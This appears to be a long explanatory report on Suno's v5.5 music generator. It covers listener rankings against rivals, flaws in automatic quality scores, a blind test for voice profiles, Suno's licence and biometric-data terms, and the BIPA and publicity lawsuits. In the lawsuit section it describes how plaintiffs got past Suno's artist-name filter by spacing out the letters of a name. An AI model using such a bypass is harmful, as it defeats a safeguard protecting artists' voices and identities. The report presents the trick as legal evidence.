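*Qwen-Music Technical Report*, from July 2026, reproduces the company's ranking of models for music with vocals. Suno v5.5 was first with 1,170 points from 8,999 samples, and v5 had 1,095 points from 9,699, each with a margin of error of 7 points. A 75-point lead means that listeners would choose v5.5 over v5 about 61% of the time. The gap was smaller for instrumental music, where Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* had v5.5 at 1,171 and v5 at 1,137 in September. With that lead, listeners would choose v5.5 55% of the time.

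These votes don't measure exactly what a Suno user might care about. Under the current rules in Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, each model writes its own lyrics and makes one track per prompt. Voters need to hear only 10 seconds of each track, so a song with a strong opening and a dull second half could do well. A model can also gain votes for lyrics that a songwriter would have replaced.

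In two papers, developers of rival systems compared their own generators with both v5 and v5.5, which allows an indirect comparison of the two versions. The Qwen Team recruited 50 professionals with music-making experience, and three of them judged each pair. They chose Qwen-Music over v5 in 55.4% of votes and over v5.5 in 50.3%. By the formula above, this implies that v5.5 would win about 55% of votes against v5.

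When the same votes are split by genre, v5.5 rates higher than v5 in six of the eight genres. Its biggest lead was in hip-hop (1,205 to 1,018), but it was well behind in metal and hard rock (880 to 1,058). The report gives no sample sizes by genre, but its rating of 202 for one rival in jazz suggests that some of the samples were very small.

The other paper, *YuE2* (2026), describes an open-weight song generator, which anyone can download. Sixty-two listeners with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research compared anonymous pairs of songs based on 192 prompts. The test included two versions of YuE2, an ordinary one and a "best-of-8" version that made eight songs and used automatic scores to pick one. The table shows how often the listeners preferred the Suno song overall, with ties split equally.

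| Suno model | Preferred to ordinary YuE2 | Preferred to YuE2 best-of-8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v4.5 | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| v5 | 54.2% | 49.8% |
| v5.5 | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| v6 | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| v6-wild | 48.8% | 52.5% |

Each figure comes from 204 to 218 judgments and has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points. v5.5 did better than v5 in one column and slightly worse in the other, so this test doesn't show which is better. Together with the much larger number of votes on Artificial Analysis, the results suggest that v5.5 was a modest improvement, mainly in songs with vocals.

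The sung words are clearer in v5.5 than in v5. Both papers used software to transcribe the singing and counted the phonemes (speech sounds) that didn't match the lyrics. The error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.0% in *YuE2* and from 6.8% to 4.2% in the Qwen Team's test. This is the best support for Suno's promise of "sharper vocals".

Individual reviews add detail but can't establish whether v5.5 is better. Jack Righteous' *How has Suno V5.5 Update Gone For You?* praises how quickly v5.5 let creators try out ideas, but finds spoken word still weak. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* advises listening early for hiss, crackle, clipping and emotionally flat phrasing. MasterForge, a company blog about mastering, compared v5 and v5.5 on five songs from piano ballad to thrash metal, using identical prompts and settings. It concludes that v5.5 adapted its frequency balance to the genre rather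 than simply sounding cleaner. The comparison used 15 audio measurements rather than a panel of listeners, and five songs are too few to establish a rule about genres.

One careful listener can show that a fault such as hiss exists by finding a single clip that has it. Showing that the fault is common, or that v5.5 has less of it than v5, requires many songs and a listener who doesn't know which model made each one.

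### Why automatic scores disagree with listeners

Many papers also report a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings. *LaDA-Band* (2026), for instance, describes a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). People use the scale differently, so if a strict listener rates one model's songs and a generous listener rates another's, the averages will differ even if the songs are equally good. The *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) dealt with this by having each volunteer rate clips from all seven models for the same five prompts.

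Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers have also trained networks to predict ratings. On two common ones, SongBench and SongEval, v5.5 scores below v5. In the Qwen Team's test, v5.5 scored lower on all 12 aspects the two networks measure, including melody, vocals and mixing. The next table compares the scores with the experts' votes, using figures from *YuE2*.

| Measure | v5 | v5.5 | v6 |
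| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SongBench average | 6.87 | 6.72 | 6.56 |
| SongEval average | 4.36 | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| Match to the prompt, from 0 to 5 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Experts' preference over YuE2 best-of-8 | 49.8% | 55.8% | 63.9% |

SongBench ranks the three models in the opposite order to the experts. The experts' votes are better evidence of which songs people like.

The scores still have some use. *SongBench* (2026) reports a rise from 6.60 for v4.5 to 6.86 for v5. The experts also heard this improvement, but SongEval's scores for the two versions were nearly the same. *TuneJury*, a network trained on people's choices, ranked 13 older systems in almost the same order as listeners did, with a correlation of 0.978. But ranking systems of very different quality is much easier than choosing between two of the best.

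Developers can also train a generator to get high scores from an automatic scorer. HeartMuLa has the highest average SongEval score in *YuE2*, at 4.55, but its developers used SongEval to select training data. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) cites this risk as the reason for adding a listening test to its automatic results.

Adherence to the prompt is a separate matter from quality. The score in the table comes from a language model that can process audio. It first gives each feature the user requested a weight from 0 to 5, then listens to the song and gives each feature a match from 0 to 5:

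adherence = sum of (weight × match) / sum of weights

If a prompt stresses the genre (weight 5, match 4) and mentions the tempo in passing (weight 1, match 0), the song scores (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (5 + 1) = 3.3. By this measure, v5 and v5.5 followed instructions equally well.

Another method, MuLan, compares embeddings of the song and the description. *SegTune* (2026) notes that MuLan has limited sensitivity to vocal identity, so a song could score well even with the wrong kind of singer. Neither method can be used to check whether a voice is Lena's.

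### Rivals in 2026

Music In Africa's *Suno unveils v5.5 music model with voice, personalisation tools* notes that Google introduced Lyria 3 Pro at almost the same time as v5.5. The vocal ranking from July allows a direct comparison of the two models. The last column applies the Elo formula to the ratings.

| Rival | Rating | Expected share preferring v5.5 (1,170) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mureka V8 | 1,137 | 55% |
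| Qwen-Music (entered as JazzCat) | 1,116 | 58% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 1,091 | 61% |
| Google Lyria 3 Pro | 1,082 | 62% |
| ElevenLabs' Eleven Music | 1,022 | 70% |
| Udio v1.5 Allegro | 968 | 76% |

v5.5 was the best-liked singing model on that board, though its lead over Mureka was not wide. The two were effectively tied for instrumental music in September, when Mureka V9 had 1,177 points and v5.5 had 1,171. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), published the same month v5.5 came out, had already found that the gap between Suno and other commercial systems was narrowing in song generation.

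There is less evidence on the open-weight models of early 2026. ACE-Step 1.5 and HeartMuLa had SongBench averages of 6.01 and 6.25, compared with 6.72 for v5.5, but the previous table is a good reason not to rely on those averages alone. YuE2 came out in September. Experts preferred v5.5 in 89 comparisons and ordinary YuE2 in 77, with 42 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So by the time Suno retired v5.5, there was a free model that these listeners considered about as good.

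v6 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*. In early November, it scored 1,144 and the free v6-mini scored 1,132, close enough that either could be first. Mureka V9.5 followed at 1,102, Lyria 3.5 at 1,051 and Eleven Music v2.5 at 1,016.

v6's rating of 1,144 can't be compared directly with v5.5's 1,170, because they come from different boards. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so each board fixes one model at 1,000, and the two boards chose different models. v5.5 isn't on the new board. We can roughly compare how far each Suno model was ahead of the same rivals.

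| Rival on both boards | v5.5's lead in July | v6's lead in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 88 | 96 |
| Eleven Music | 148 | 145 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 79 | 146 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 76 | 154 |

v6 did about as well as v5.5 against two of the rivals and much better against the other two. The voters may have changed as well, because Artificial Analysis now counts only evaluators it has vetted. The experts who heard YuE2 also liked v6 more than v5.5, by 7 to 8 points in each column. Neither gap is conclusive alone, but all this evidence is consistent with Axios' report that Suno's Jack Brody called the new models higher quality.

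v6 is probably not a dramatic improvement over v5.5. Roo Knows describes a Japanese reviewer who couldn't clearly tell the two apart on launch day and found about half of the songs from v6-wild unusable. v6 also seems to have lost some of the clarity of v5.5. *YuE2* reports a phoneme error rate of 7.6% for v6, although this is based on the best of four transcriptions.

### Does a voice profile sound like its owner?

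The public accounts of Voices come from individual users, and they differ on how closely it reproduces the user's voice. The podcast AI Music Revolution describes the result as "Suno influenced by you singing", not a replica of the user. Sonilo reports a test in which a clean vocal and a poorly written prompt produced a recognizable voice in a boring song. Both could be right, because friends may recognize a voice that its owner finds slightly off.

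Users are also poor judges of their own recorded voices, because people normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Even a perfect recording can sound wrong to them. A sibling or bandmate is a better judge.

Researchers usually measure likeness with speaker similarity, a score that can also be used for an ownership check and that depends on the network that computes it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the same set of cloned speech scored 0.944 with one network, 0.866 with another and 0.766 with a third. A score of 0.85 for a Suno song would therefore mean little without scores from the same network for real recordings of the singer and of other people. Testers would also have to isolate the vocals with stem separation first, which can alter the voice.

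*VIPBench* (2026) describes a way to check whether such a network matches listeners' judgments of which voices sound alike. It takes 400 pairs of different speakers and compares how often listeners mistake the two for the same person with how close together the network places their voices. A network could be excellent at telling speakers apart and still not match listeners' judgments of similarity.

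Human ratings of likeness can also mislead, because listeners react to the whole recording. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) compares two ways of cloning speech. One copies the voice with a clean studio sound, while the other also reproduces the acoustics of the original recording. Listeners chose the second as the closer match in 72.1% of decided votes, but only 22.7% found it clearer. If Lena's sample includes the sound of her car, a song that reproduces that sound may seem more like her than a clean one.

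How closely a cloned voice matches the original also varies from person to person. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) found that listeners rated clones of accented Mandarin speakers as less similar to the originals than clones of standard speakers. The study tested speech, so its finding may not apply to singing. Still, one user's success with Voices is weak evidence that it will work as well for someone else.

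### Does a Custom Model sound like its maker's catalogue?

The trials described earlier relied on testers who knew which model they were hearing. A developer might instead measure the resemblance with the Fréchet audio distance, which compares two collections of music, not two songs. A network turns every clip into an embedding, and the formula compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. If the embedding were a single number, it would be

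distance = (average of A − average of B)² + (spread of A − spread of B)²

Suppose that number measures how bright the recording sounds, and the catalogue has an average of 5 and a spread of 2. A Custom Model whose songs average 5 with a spread of 1 has a distance of 1 from the catalogue. Ordinary v5.5, with an average of 7 and a spread of 2, has a distance of 4. Real embeddings have many numbers, and the full formula also accounts for how they vary together.

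This measure can't distinguish learning a style from memorizing songs, because a Custom Model that copied the catalogue perfectly would score 0, the best possible result. It also needs a lot of music. Six three-minute tracks yield 108 ten-second clips, but clips from the same song resemble each other, so they hold much less information than 108 separate songs would. A listener who knows the catalogue will notice a copied chorus and needs only a few dozen songs.

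### A blind test for either feature

v5.5 is gone, but this test works with any model that offers the feature in question. Suppose Lena wants to know whether her voice profile makes songs sound like her, and her brother agrees to listen.

1. She prepares 20 short sets of lyrics, each with a style prompt. She generates each one once with her profile and once without it, changing nothing else.
2. She keeps the first song from every generation, even if the second is better.
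3. A friend tosses a coin to decide the order of each pair, renames the files "01A", "01B" and so on, and keeps the key. The friend also removes titles and cover images and evens out the volume.
4. Her brother hears at least 30 seconds of both songs in each pair and answers one question: which singer is Lena? He has to choose, even if he is guessing.
5. Nobody looks at the key until he has finished all 20.

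The test takes 40 generations, or 400 credits, worth $1.60 on the Pro plan. For a Custom Model, the listener should know the catalogue and be asked instead which song could have come from it.

If her brother can't tell the difference, each answer is a coin toss. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 right and wrong answers. Exactly 15 are right in 15,504 of them, 16 in 4,845, 17 in 1,140, 18 in 190, 19 in 20 and all 20 in one. So

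P(at least 15 right by guessing) = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that he hears a difference. A score of 14 is weaker evidence, because guessing produces 14 or more about 5.8% of the time.

A low score is harder to interpret, because he could miss 15 even if he usually picks the right song. If his true rate were 70%, he would reach 15 in only about 42% of such tests. If his true rate were 80%, he would reach it in about 80% of them. Even a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with true rates from roughly 53% to 89%. A larger test narrows this range, but adding a second listener who hears the same 20 pairs doesn't give 40 independent results, because if the profile happened to work badly on one song, both listeners would probably get it wrong.

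The song made without the feature has to be a fair comparison. If Suno gives that song to a baritone, Lena's brother will pick out his sister's song even if her profile doesn't sound much like her. She should ask for a similar kind of singer in both prompts, such as "female alto, soft voice". A stricter version replaces Suno's singer with a profile made by a friend who sounds a little like Lena and agrees to take part. For a Custom Model, the style prompt should describe the catalogue well, since the test is whether training adds anything that a good description doesn't.

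It also helps to check how reliable the listener is. In *YuE2*, every batch of 32 questions included five hidden checks, each either two identical recordings or an earlier pair in reverse order. Experts had to get at least four right for the batch to pass. Lena could repeat three pairs in reverse order to see whether her brother's answers stay the same, and leave the repeats out of the score.

Finally, he could listen again and say which song in each pair he likes more. The answers may well differ, as they did for HeyGen's voices, where the closer match was the less clear recording.

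### Why choosing the best song misleads

Online demonstrations often present the best of many songs, which can make a feature look good even if it does nothing. Suppose Lena makes eight songs with her profile, picks her favorite and compares it with one song made without the profile. If the profile makes no difference, each of the nine songs is equally likely to be the best, so there is an 8/9 (89%) chance that the best one was made with the profile.

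Making the same number of songs on each side removes this advantage. MasterForge did this, generating four songs per version before selecting. But the selected songs still show what a model can do with some luck, not what a user typically gets. Choosing between two songs, as Suno's users do every time, is closer to normal use.

How songs are chosen also matters, because selecting them by automatic scores can raise those scores without much effect on expert preference. When YuE2 used automatic scores to select the best of eight songs, its SongBench average rose from 6.73 to 6.96, but experts' average preference for it over the six commercial systems rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%.

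Repeating a test until it succeeds has the same effect as picking the best song. If Lena tries three slider positions, runs the full test on each and reports only the highest score, the chance of scoring 15 or more at least once by guessing rises from 2.1% to about 6%. She can avoid this by choosing the slider position with a few practice songs, then running the test once with 20 new pairs.

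## What users grant Suno over their voices and recordings

Anyone who saved a voice profile or uploaded a track to v5.5 gave Suno permanent permission to use the recording without payment. Suno could also train its own models on it, and offered no clearly stated way to opt out of this and still use Voices. Users of v6 accept much the same terms.

### The two versions of the terms

Suno revised its terms of service on 26 March 2026, the day it released v5.5. Those terms were still in force in August, according to *Suno Terms of Service* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. New terms took effect on 3 September, six days before Suno retired v5.5. ConductAtlas reports that existing users had 30 days to close their accounts, and that staying counted as accepting the new terms.

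ConductAtlas quotes many clauses, but a language model writes most of its summaries and nobody checks them. The table marks the entries that are based only on a summary.

| Subject | Terms of 26 March 2026 | Terms effective 3 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence over uploads | Worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free | The same (summary only) |
| Payment to the user | None | None, for content or for a saved voice |
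| Whose voice | Only the user's own | Presumably the same |
| Removing a voice | Suno could remove one it judged not to be the user's | Suno may still remove voices |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration (summary only) | Individual arbitration, with no class actions or jury trials (summary only) |

### The licence over recordings

Suno's terms call the material a user supplies a "Submission". For Submissions, the March terms gave Suno the right to "use, reproduce, store, modify, distribute, create derivative works", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content* (2026).

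The licence was non-exclusive, so a songwriter who uploaded a demo could still release it or license it to someone else. It was also perpetual and irrevocable, so closing the account didn't end it. Suno could pass the rights on to others, including any company that later bought Suno.

The reference to training is easy to miss because it appears inside a promise by the user. In the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Perpetual AI Training License Over User Submissions*, users promised Suno that it needed no one else's permission, and owed no one else money, for using their Submissions "to train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve the Service". The quoted words don't grant a licence, despite the page's title. Suno's permission comes from the broad licence described above, and Suno confirms in its privacy notice that it trains on voice data.

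A Custom Model was private to its owner, but the tracks used to make it were Submissions, so Suno could also train its shared models on them. A few songs would be a tiny part of that training set and would be unlikely to make a later model sound like their singer, but the singer could not check whether Suno had used them.

Under the September terms, uses by Suno and other users are "made without compensation to you or any other provider of the Submissions". ConductAtlas' *No Compensation for Content License Grant* (2026) shows that this covers both songs and Voice Models, Suno's term for saved voices.

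Some professional artists have better terms. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' (2026) *Class Action Complaint* against Suno, discussed below, cites the company's agreements with the music companies Warner and BMG. Warner's artists can choose whether to allow the use of their voices in new AI-generated recordings, and BMG pays artists who choose to take part.

### The own-voice rule

Users agreed that they could "only create a Voice Model resembling your own voice", according to the terms quoted by ConductAtlas. The rule had no exception for consent, so a producer who saved a singer's voice with the singer's approval would still have broken it. The singer would have had to make the profile in their own account. The spoken check couldn't enforce the rule, because passing it didn't show that the singer owned the account.

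Users also agreed not to upload anyone else's voice when making a profile, but according to its help page, Suno accepted full mixes and extracted the vocal. Uploading a finished song with a backing singer would have broken the terms even if the software isolated the lead perfectly. Users could avoid this by uploading an unaccompanied solo recording.

Suno could remove a Voice Model at any time if it decided, "in our sole discretion", that the voice wasn't the user's. Software that compares voices makes mistakes, so some users could have lost profiles of their own voices. Users had good reason to keep the original recording, both as evidence and for making a new profile. The September terms also have a more general clause, which the tracker ConductAtlas lists as *Suno May Monitor Alter or Remove Content and Voice Model* (2026).

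A user who lost a profile could expect little compensation. The September terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, cap Suno's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the last six months. After six months, the cap is $100 for a Pro subscriber paying $10 a month and $180 for a Premier subscriber paying $30 a month. Local law may not allow such a limit in every case.

According to the same site's summary, users are also not allowed to train other AI systems on their Voice Models or on songs made with Suno. Lena, the singer in the earlier examples, could therefore train an ACE-Step adapter on her own recordings, but not on Suno's imitations of her voice.

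### How long Suno keeps voice data

Suno also revised its privacy notice on the day v5.5 came out. ConductAtlas (2026) compared that version with the next one, dated 23 June, and found that the only changes were a new date and contact details for a European representative. The June notice was still in force in late October, so the clauses on voice data stayed the same throughout the lifetime of v5.5.

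Under this notice, Suno may store voice recordings to create voice models and generate songs. The clauses quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Privacy Policy* (2026) also allow Suno to use biometric information "to train and enhance the models that power our Services" and to disclose that information to affiliates and service providers. An earlier version, Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024), lists the types of service providers Suno uses, including hosting, storage, security and advertising companies. In it, Suno promises not to sell users' information.

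Suno keeps biometric information for up to three years after the user's last interaction with the company, according to ConductAtlas' *Biometric Data Three-Year Retention Limit* (2026). If a user saves a voice profile in June 2026 and last uses Suno on 1 December 2027, the company could keep the data until 1 December 2030. Using Suno again before then, even without the voice profile, would restart the three years.

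Users can ask Suno by email to delete their data sooner. In the 2024 notice, Suno promises to comply within a reasonable time, but it may keep what it needs to maintain an account, perform a contract, comply with the law or carry out audits. It may also keep anonymized data for any lawful purpose.

The notice's passage on deletion doesn't mention models that Suno has already trained. These models contain no separate file of Lena's voice to delete, because her recordings only slightly changed weights that many other recordings also shaped. To remove her recordings' influence reliably, Suno would have to retrain a model without them. Her voice profile and Custom Model should be easier to delete, since they belong to her account alone.

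Users apparently could not refuse training and still use Voices. ConductAtlas finds no clearly stated opt-out, though this is another machine-written summary. According to Isbell and colleagues, users also had to agree to "the processing of voice-related data that may be considered biometric information" before uploading a voice. Anyone who objects to training could instead use ACE-Step 1.5, which can imitate a voice on the singer's own computer.

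### The 2025 data breach

In November 2025, hackers took data on about 55.3 million Suno accounts. The breach became public in July 2026 and led to lawsuits. Leaked files also revealed some sources of Suno's training music. The breach happened four months before Suno launched Voices, so it can't have exposed voice profiles made with the feature.

According to the 2024 privacy notice, the information Suno collected before the breach included names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, usernames, passwords, records of activity and uploaded recordings. The notice doesn't show which of these the hackers took. Outside payment companies collected card and bank details, which Suno didn't store, according to the notice.

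Users have good reason to delete voice profiles they no longer use, because they can't change their voice the way they can change a stolen password.

### A private profile and a published song

Only the owner of a voice profile could use it, but Suno let other people remix or cover a shared song, including the voice in it, if the owner allowed it.

Suppose Lena publishes her ballad and allows remixes, and Omar turns it into a dance track. Her voice can appear in his song, and Suno owes her nothing for it. But Omar doesn't get her profile, so he can't simply select her voice for an unrelated song. Turning off remixing later should prevent new versions, but Suno doesn't say it would remove Omar's.

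It is less clear whether he could save the voice from his remix and use it again. Isbell and colleagues describe a demonstration for their lawsuit in which they typed "The Chicks", the name of a country band, into v5.5, saved the vocals of the resulting song as a reusable voice, and had it sing advertising lines for Ford and Popeyes. Suno didn't require the band's consent. The demonstration may have used the older Persona feature, which remained in the Voices menu. Suno's FAQ doesn't say whether the same method would work on a remix of another user's song, though the own-voice rule seems to forbid it.

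### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints, eye scans and face scans, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains. Before collecting such data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Suno's limit matches the three-year deadline.

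People can sue under BIPA without proving a financial loss. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if higher, plus legal fees. Since a 2024 amendment, repeatedly collecting the same data from one person by the same method counts as one violation. A company that collected voiceprints from 2,000 people could therefore owe them $2 million if the violations were negligent, or $10 million if they were reckless.

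The Voices feature probably involved something close to a voiceprint, because Suno had to compare the singing with the spoken phrase. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, in which a federal court declined to rule for Meta before trial. The firm advises that processing voices in a way that could identify people is risky even if a company never uses the data that way.

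The main legal question about Voices would therefore be whether Suno properly obtained consent. A 2023 decision about Amazon's Alexa shows how strict a court can be about this. Maatman and Zmick conclude in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* that privacy notices should be as specific as possible. Suno's phrase "may be considered biometric information" is vague by that standard, though a court would consider everything Suno told the user.

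### The musicians' lawsuits

The biometric lawsuits against Suno concern the recordings it used to train its models, not the profiles that users made in Voices. The songwriter David Woulard leads the first, a proposed class action filed in an Illinois federal court in October 2025. Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) alleges that Suno took voiceprints from musicians' performances without following BIPA. In January 2026, Suno (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction or move it elsewhere. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) still listed the case in late May.

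BIPA claims appeal to musicians because the claims may avoid the fair use defense, which AI companies rely on in copyright cases. In ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, the law professor Matthew Kugler explains that a biometric case depends on exactly what data the company collected. If Suno argues that its data isn't biometric, the musicians will have to prove that the data can identify them as a fingerprint can.

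This may be difficult, because a network can learn to sing from compressed audio without computing a speaker embedding for each singer. In a similar case, Google (2026) makes the related argument that the plaintiffs don't allege it isolated or extracted any voiceprints. Unlike Voices users, the musicians were never asked for consent, and it is uncertain whether Suno ever had their voiceprints.

Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians filed the second lawsuit in a Massachusetts federal court on 31 August 2026. Most of their complaint is about the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. They also propose a subclass of Illinois musicians whose voiceprints Suno allegedly took from recordings, according to Interspace Music's *Jason Isbell Leads Proposed Class Action Against Suno*.

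Their main evidence comes from typing names into Suno. Entering "buddy guy" into v5.5 produced an electric Chicago blues song with a raw male vocal, which they say evokes Buddy Guy. Suno's filter replaced "tom waits" with general styles, but "t o m w a i t s" got past it and produced a blues rock song that they say evokes the singer's gravelly voice. They argue that such results are possible only because Suno trained its models to link names with artists' identities.

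These examples show that Suno's system recognized the names, but they are weaker evidence that it stored the voices. Suno uses language models to expand prompts, and a language model trained on written articles could describe Tom Waits's voice as gravelly. A music model could then produce a gravelly singer from that description alone. A better test would be to ask listeners whether songs made from an artist's name sound more like the artist than songs made from a detailed description that omits the name.

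A Suno spokesperson similarly said that current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of music (Bruce Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno has also argued that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*).

Sixteen more musicians and estates joined on 24 November, bringing the total to 20. The amended complaint also covers v6. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, but the plaintiffs argue that a record label's licence doesn't include an artist's identity. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because of the new filing. Houghton reports no ruling on Suno's arguments, so the denial is not a sign that the musicians are likely to win.

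Under Suno's terms, a Voices user would probably have to take a complaint to individual arbitration. Musicians who never had a Suno account haven't agreed to arbitrate.

### Voice data in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a voice recording is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify the person or confirm their identity. Companies may not process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The UK has similar rules.

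Suno's spoken check fits this definition well because it is meant to confirm whose voice is in the sample. Song generation fits less clearly because it is meant to imitate the singer rather than identify them.

European law may also give users more room to refuse training. They can withdraw consent at any time, and regulators can question whether consent is freely given if users must agree to data uses the service doesn't need. Suno needs a user's recording to imitate their voice, but it doesn't obviously need to train its next model on that recording. If a company relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, users can object, though the company may continue using their data if it has compelling reasons.

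Suno processes European users' data in the United States and says the transfer is necessary to perform its contract with them. In its June notice, Suno names VeraSafe as its data protection representative for the EU and UK. It is unclear which Europeans could use Voices.

### A checklist before uploading

Users promise Suno that their uploads will not violate "any third party's rights" (quoted in ConductAtlas, 2026). Because the licence is irrevocable, it is best to get any permission needed from others in writing before uploading. That permission should specifically cover AI training and Suno's permanent, unpaid licence, since permission to release a song may cover neither. If someone doesn't agree or can't be reached, it is better to leave the track out.

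- For a co-written song, ask every co-writer. In the United States, one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone but must share any income from it, while some other countries require everyone's agreement. Also check who owns the recording, because they may not be the people who wrote the song.
- For samples and leased beats, check whether the licence allows AI training and lets you pass rights on to another company. A licence to use a drum loop in one song may allow neither. You may be able to upload a version without the loop.
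- For session singers and players, get consent to train a Custom Model that may imitate their performances. Leave other singers out of a voice profile entirely, because Suno's rule makes no exception for consent.
- If you have a contract with a label or publisher, check who owns the recordings and songs. An exclusive contract may also restrict new performances, including a solo recording made only for Voices. Ask who controls the use of your name and voice, and get written approval if the contract doesn't say.

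## Releasing a song: ownership, downloads and distribution

Suppose Lena wants to release the country ballad she made with v5.5 in June 2026 from her own lyrics and voice profile. Suno's terms let her sell it once she has downloaded it on a paid plan. She then needs a distributor that accepts songs from v5.5, which not all do. Even if she can sell the song, in the United States she probably owns the copyright to little beyond her lyrics.

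### What Suno's terms allow

Free users may use their songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes. Paying subscribers may sell theirs, but the conditions changed on 3 September. While v5.5 was available, Suno advertised commercial rights for "new songs made" on a paid plan. According to *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide from Terms.Law, the current terms also require subscribers to download the song through Suno, within their download allowance. Recording a song as it plays doesn't meet this requirement, and the terms forbid it.

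Once Lena has downloaded the ballad, she keeps the commercial rights permanently, even if she cancels her subscription. If she cancels before downloading it, she can still play it on Suno but can't sell it. Suno's *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?* recommends keeping invoices in case a distributor asks for proof.

Terms.Law reports that nobody may sell a song made with Suno's remix features, even on a paid plan. Lena also can't sell the use of her voice profile, only songs made with it.

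The rights to a song made on the free plan are less clear if its maker later subscribes and downloads it. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* grants commercial rights to "any song" downloaded by a paying subscriber, which seems to include such a song. But Suno's *Can I distribute my songs to Spotify, etc?*, an older help page, rules out a retroactive licence. Generating a new song while subscribed is safer.

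Suno's help pages are also inconsistent about ownership. On one page, Suno tells paying users that they are "considered the owner" of their songs, while *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?* says they "generally are not considered the owner". The contract is more precise. In the clause ConductAtlas quotes, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in output that Suno owns.

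Suno passes on whatever rights it has in a song but expressly doesn't guarantee that copyright will exist. If the law gives nobody a copyright in the melody, Suno has none to pass on. Suno also warned in its November 2025 terms that other users might get the same or similar output (Darla, 2026, *Do You Own Suno AI Music?*).

Those terms also required users to cover Suno's costs if their use of a song led to a legal claim. Terms.Law finds no promise in the current terms or pricing that Suno will cover a subscriber's costs. If someone complained that the ballad resembled an existing song, Lena would have to deal with the complaint herself.

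### Which parts of the song have copyright

US copyright protects only what a human has created. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image because Stephen Thaler had listed an AI system as its only author. The court didn't have to decide how much human work is enough for copyright when a person and a program both contribute.

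The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. But people keep the copyright in their own work if it is still recognizable in the output, and they can also copyright creative changes or arrangements they make afterwards.

The table applies this to Lena's ballad. No court has ruled on a song quite like it.

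| Part | Where it came from | Likely position in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyrics | Lena wrote them | Lena owns the copyright |
| Melody and accompaniment | v5.5 generated them from a short style prompt | No copyright |
| Sung performance | v5.5 generated it in an imitation of her voice | Probably no copyright |
| The 60-second sample | Lena sang and recorded it | She owns the recording, but it isn't in the ballad |

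The sung performance is the hardest part to classify. Lena could argue that some of her own work survives in the vocal because her recording shaped it. But copyright protects a particular recorded performance, not the sound of a person's voice, and Lena never sang the performance in the ballad.

This affects what she can stop other people from doing. She can object if someone uploads the whole ballad as their own, because they have copied her lyrics, but probably not if they remove the vocal and rap over the accompaniment.

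Lena can strengthen her claim to authorship by composing the melody herself, replacing the generated vocal with her own singing, or adding live instruments. Generating 50 versions and picking the best is much weaker evidence of authorship, though Terms.Law suggests that substantial editorial choices may help. A song that starts as a Suno demo can still contain a lot of human work. Axios reports that the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with producers.

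Applicants registering a song's copyright in the US must disclose any substantial AI-generated material and claim only the human-made part. Lena could register her lyrics on their own. TuneCore's publishing service, which collects songwriting royalties, accepts only songs that humans have substantially written.

The United Kingdom has a different rule for computer-generated works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. That could be Lena, who supplied the lyrics and instructions, or Suno, which built and ran the model. If it is Suno, the assignment in its terms could pass a real copyright to her. According to Terms.Law, nobody has tested the provision on modern AI music.

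### What a download costs

Paid plans had unlimited downloads until September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) announced monthly limits of 20 downloads on Pro and 60 on Premier from 3 September. Suno says the limits make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music".

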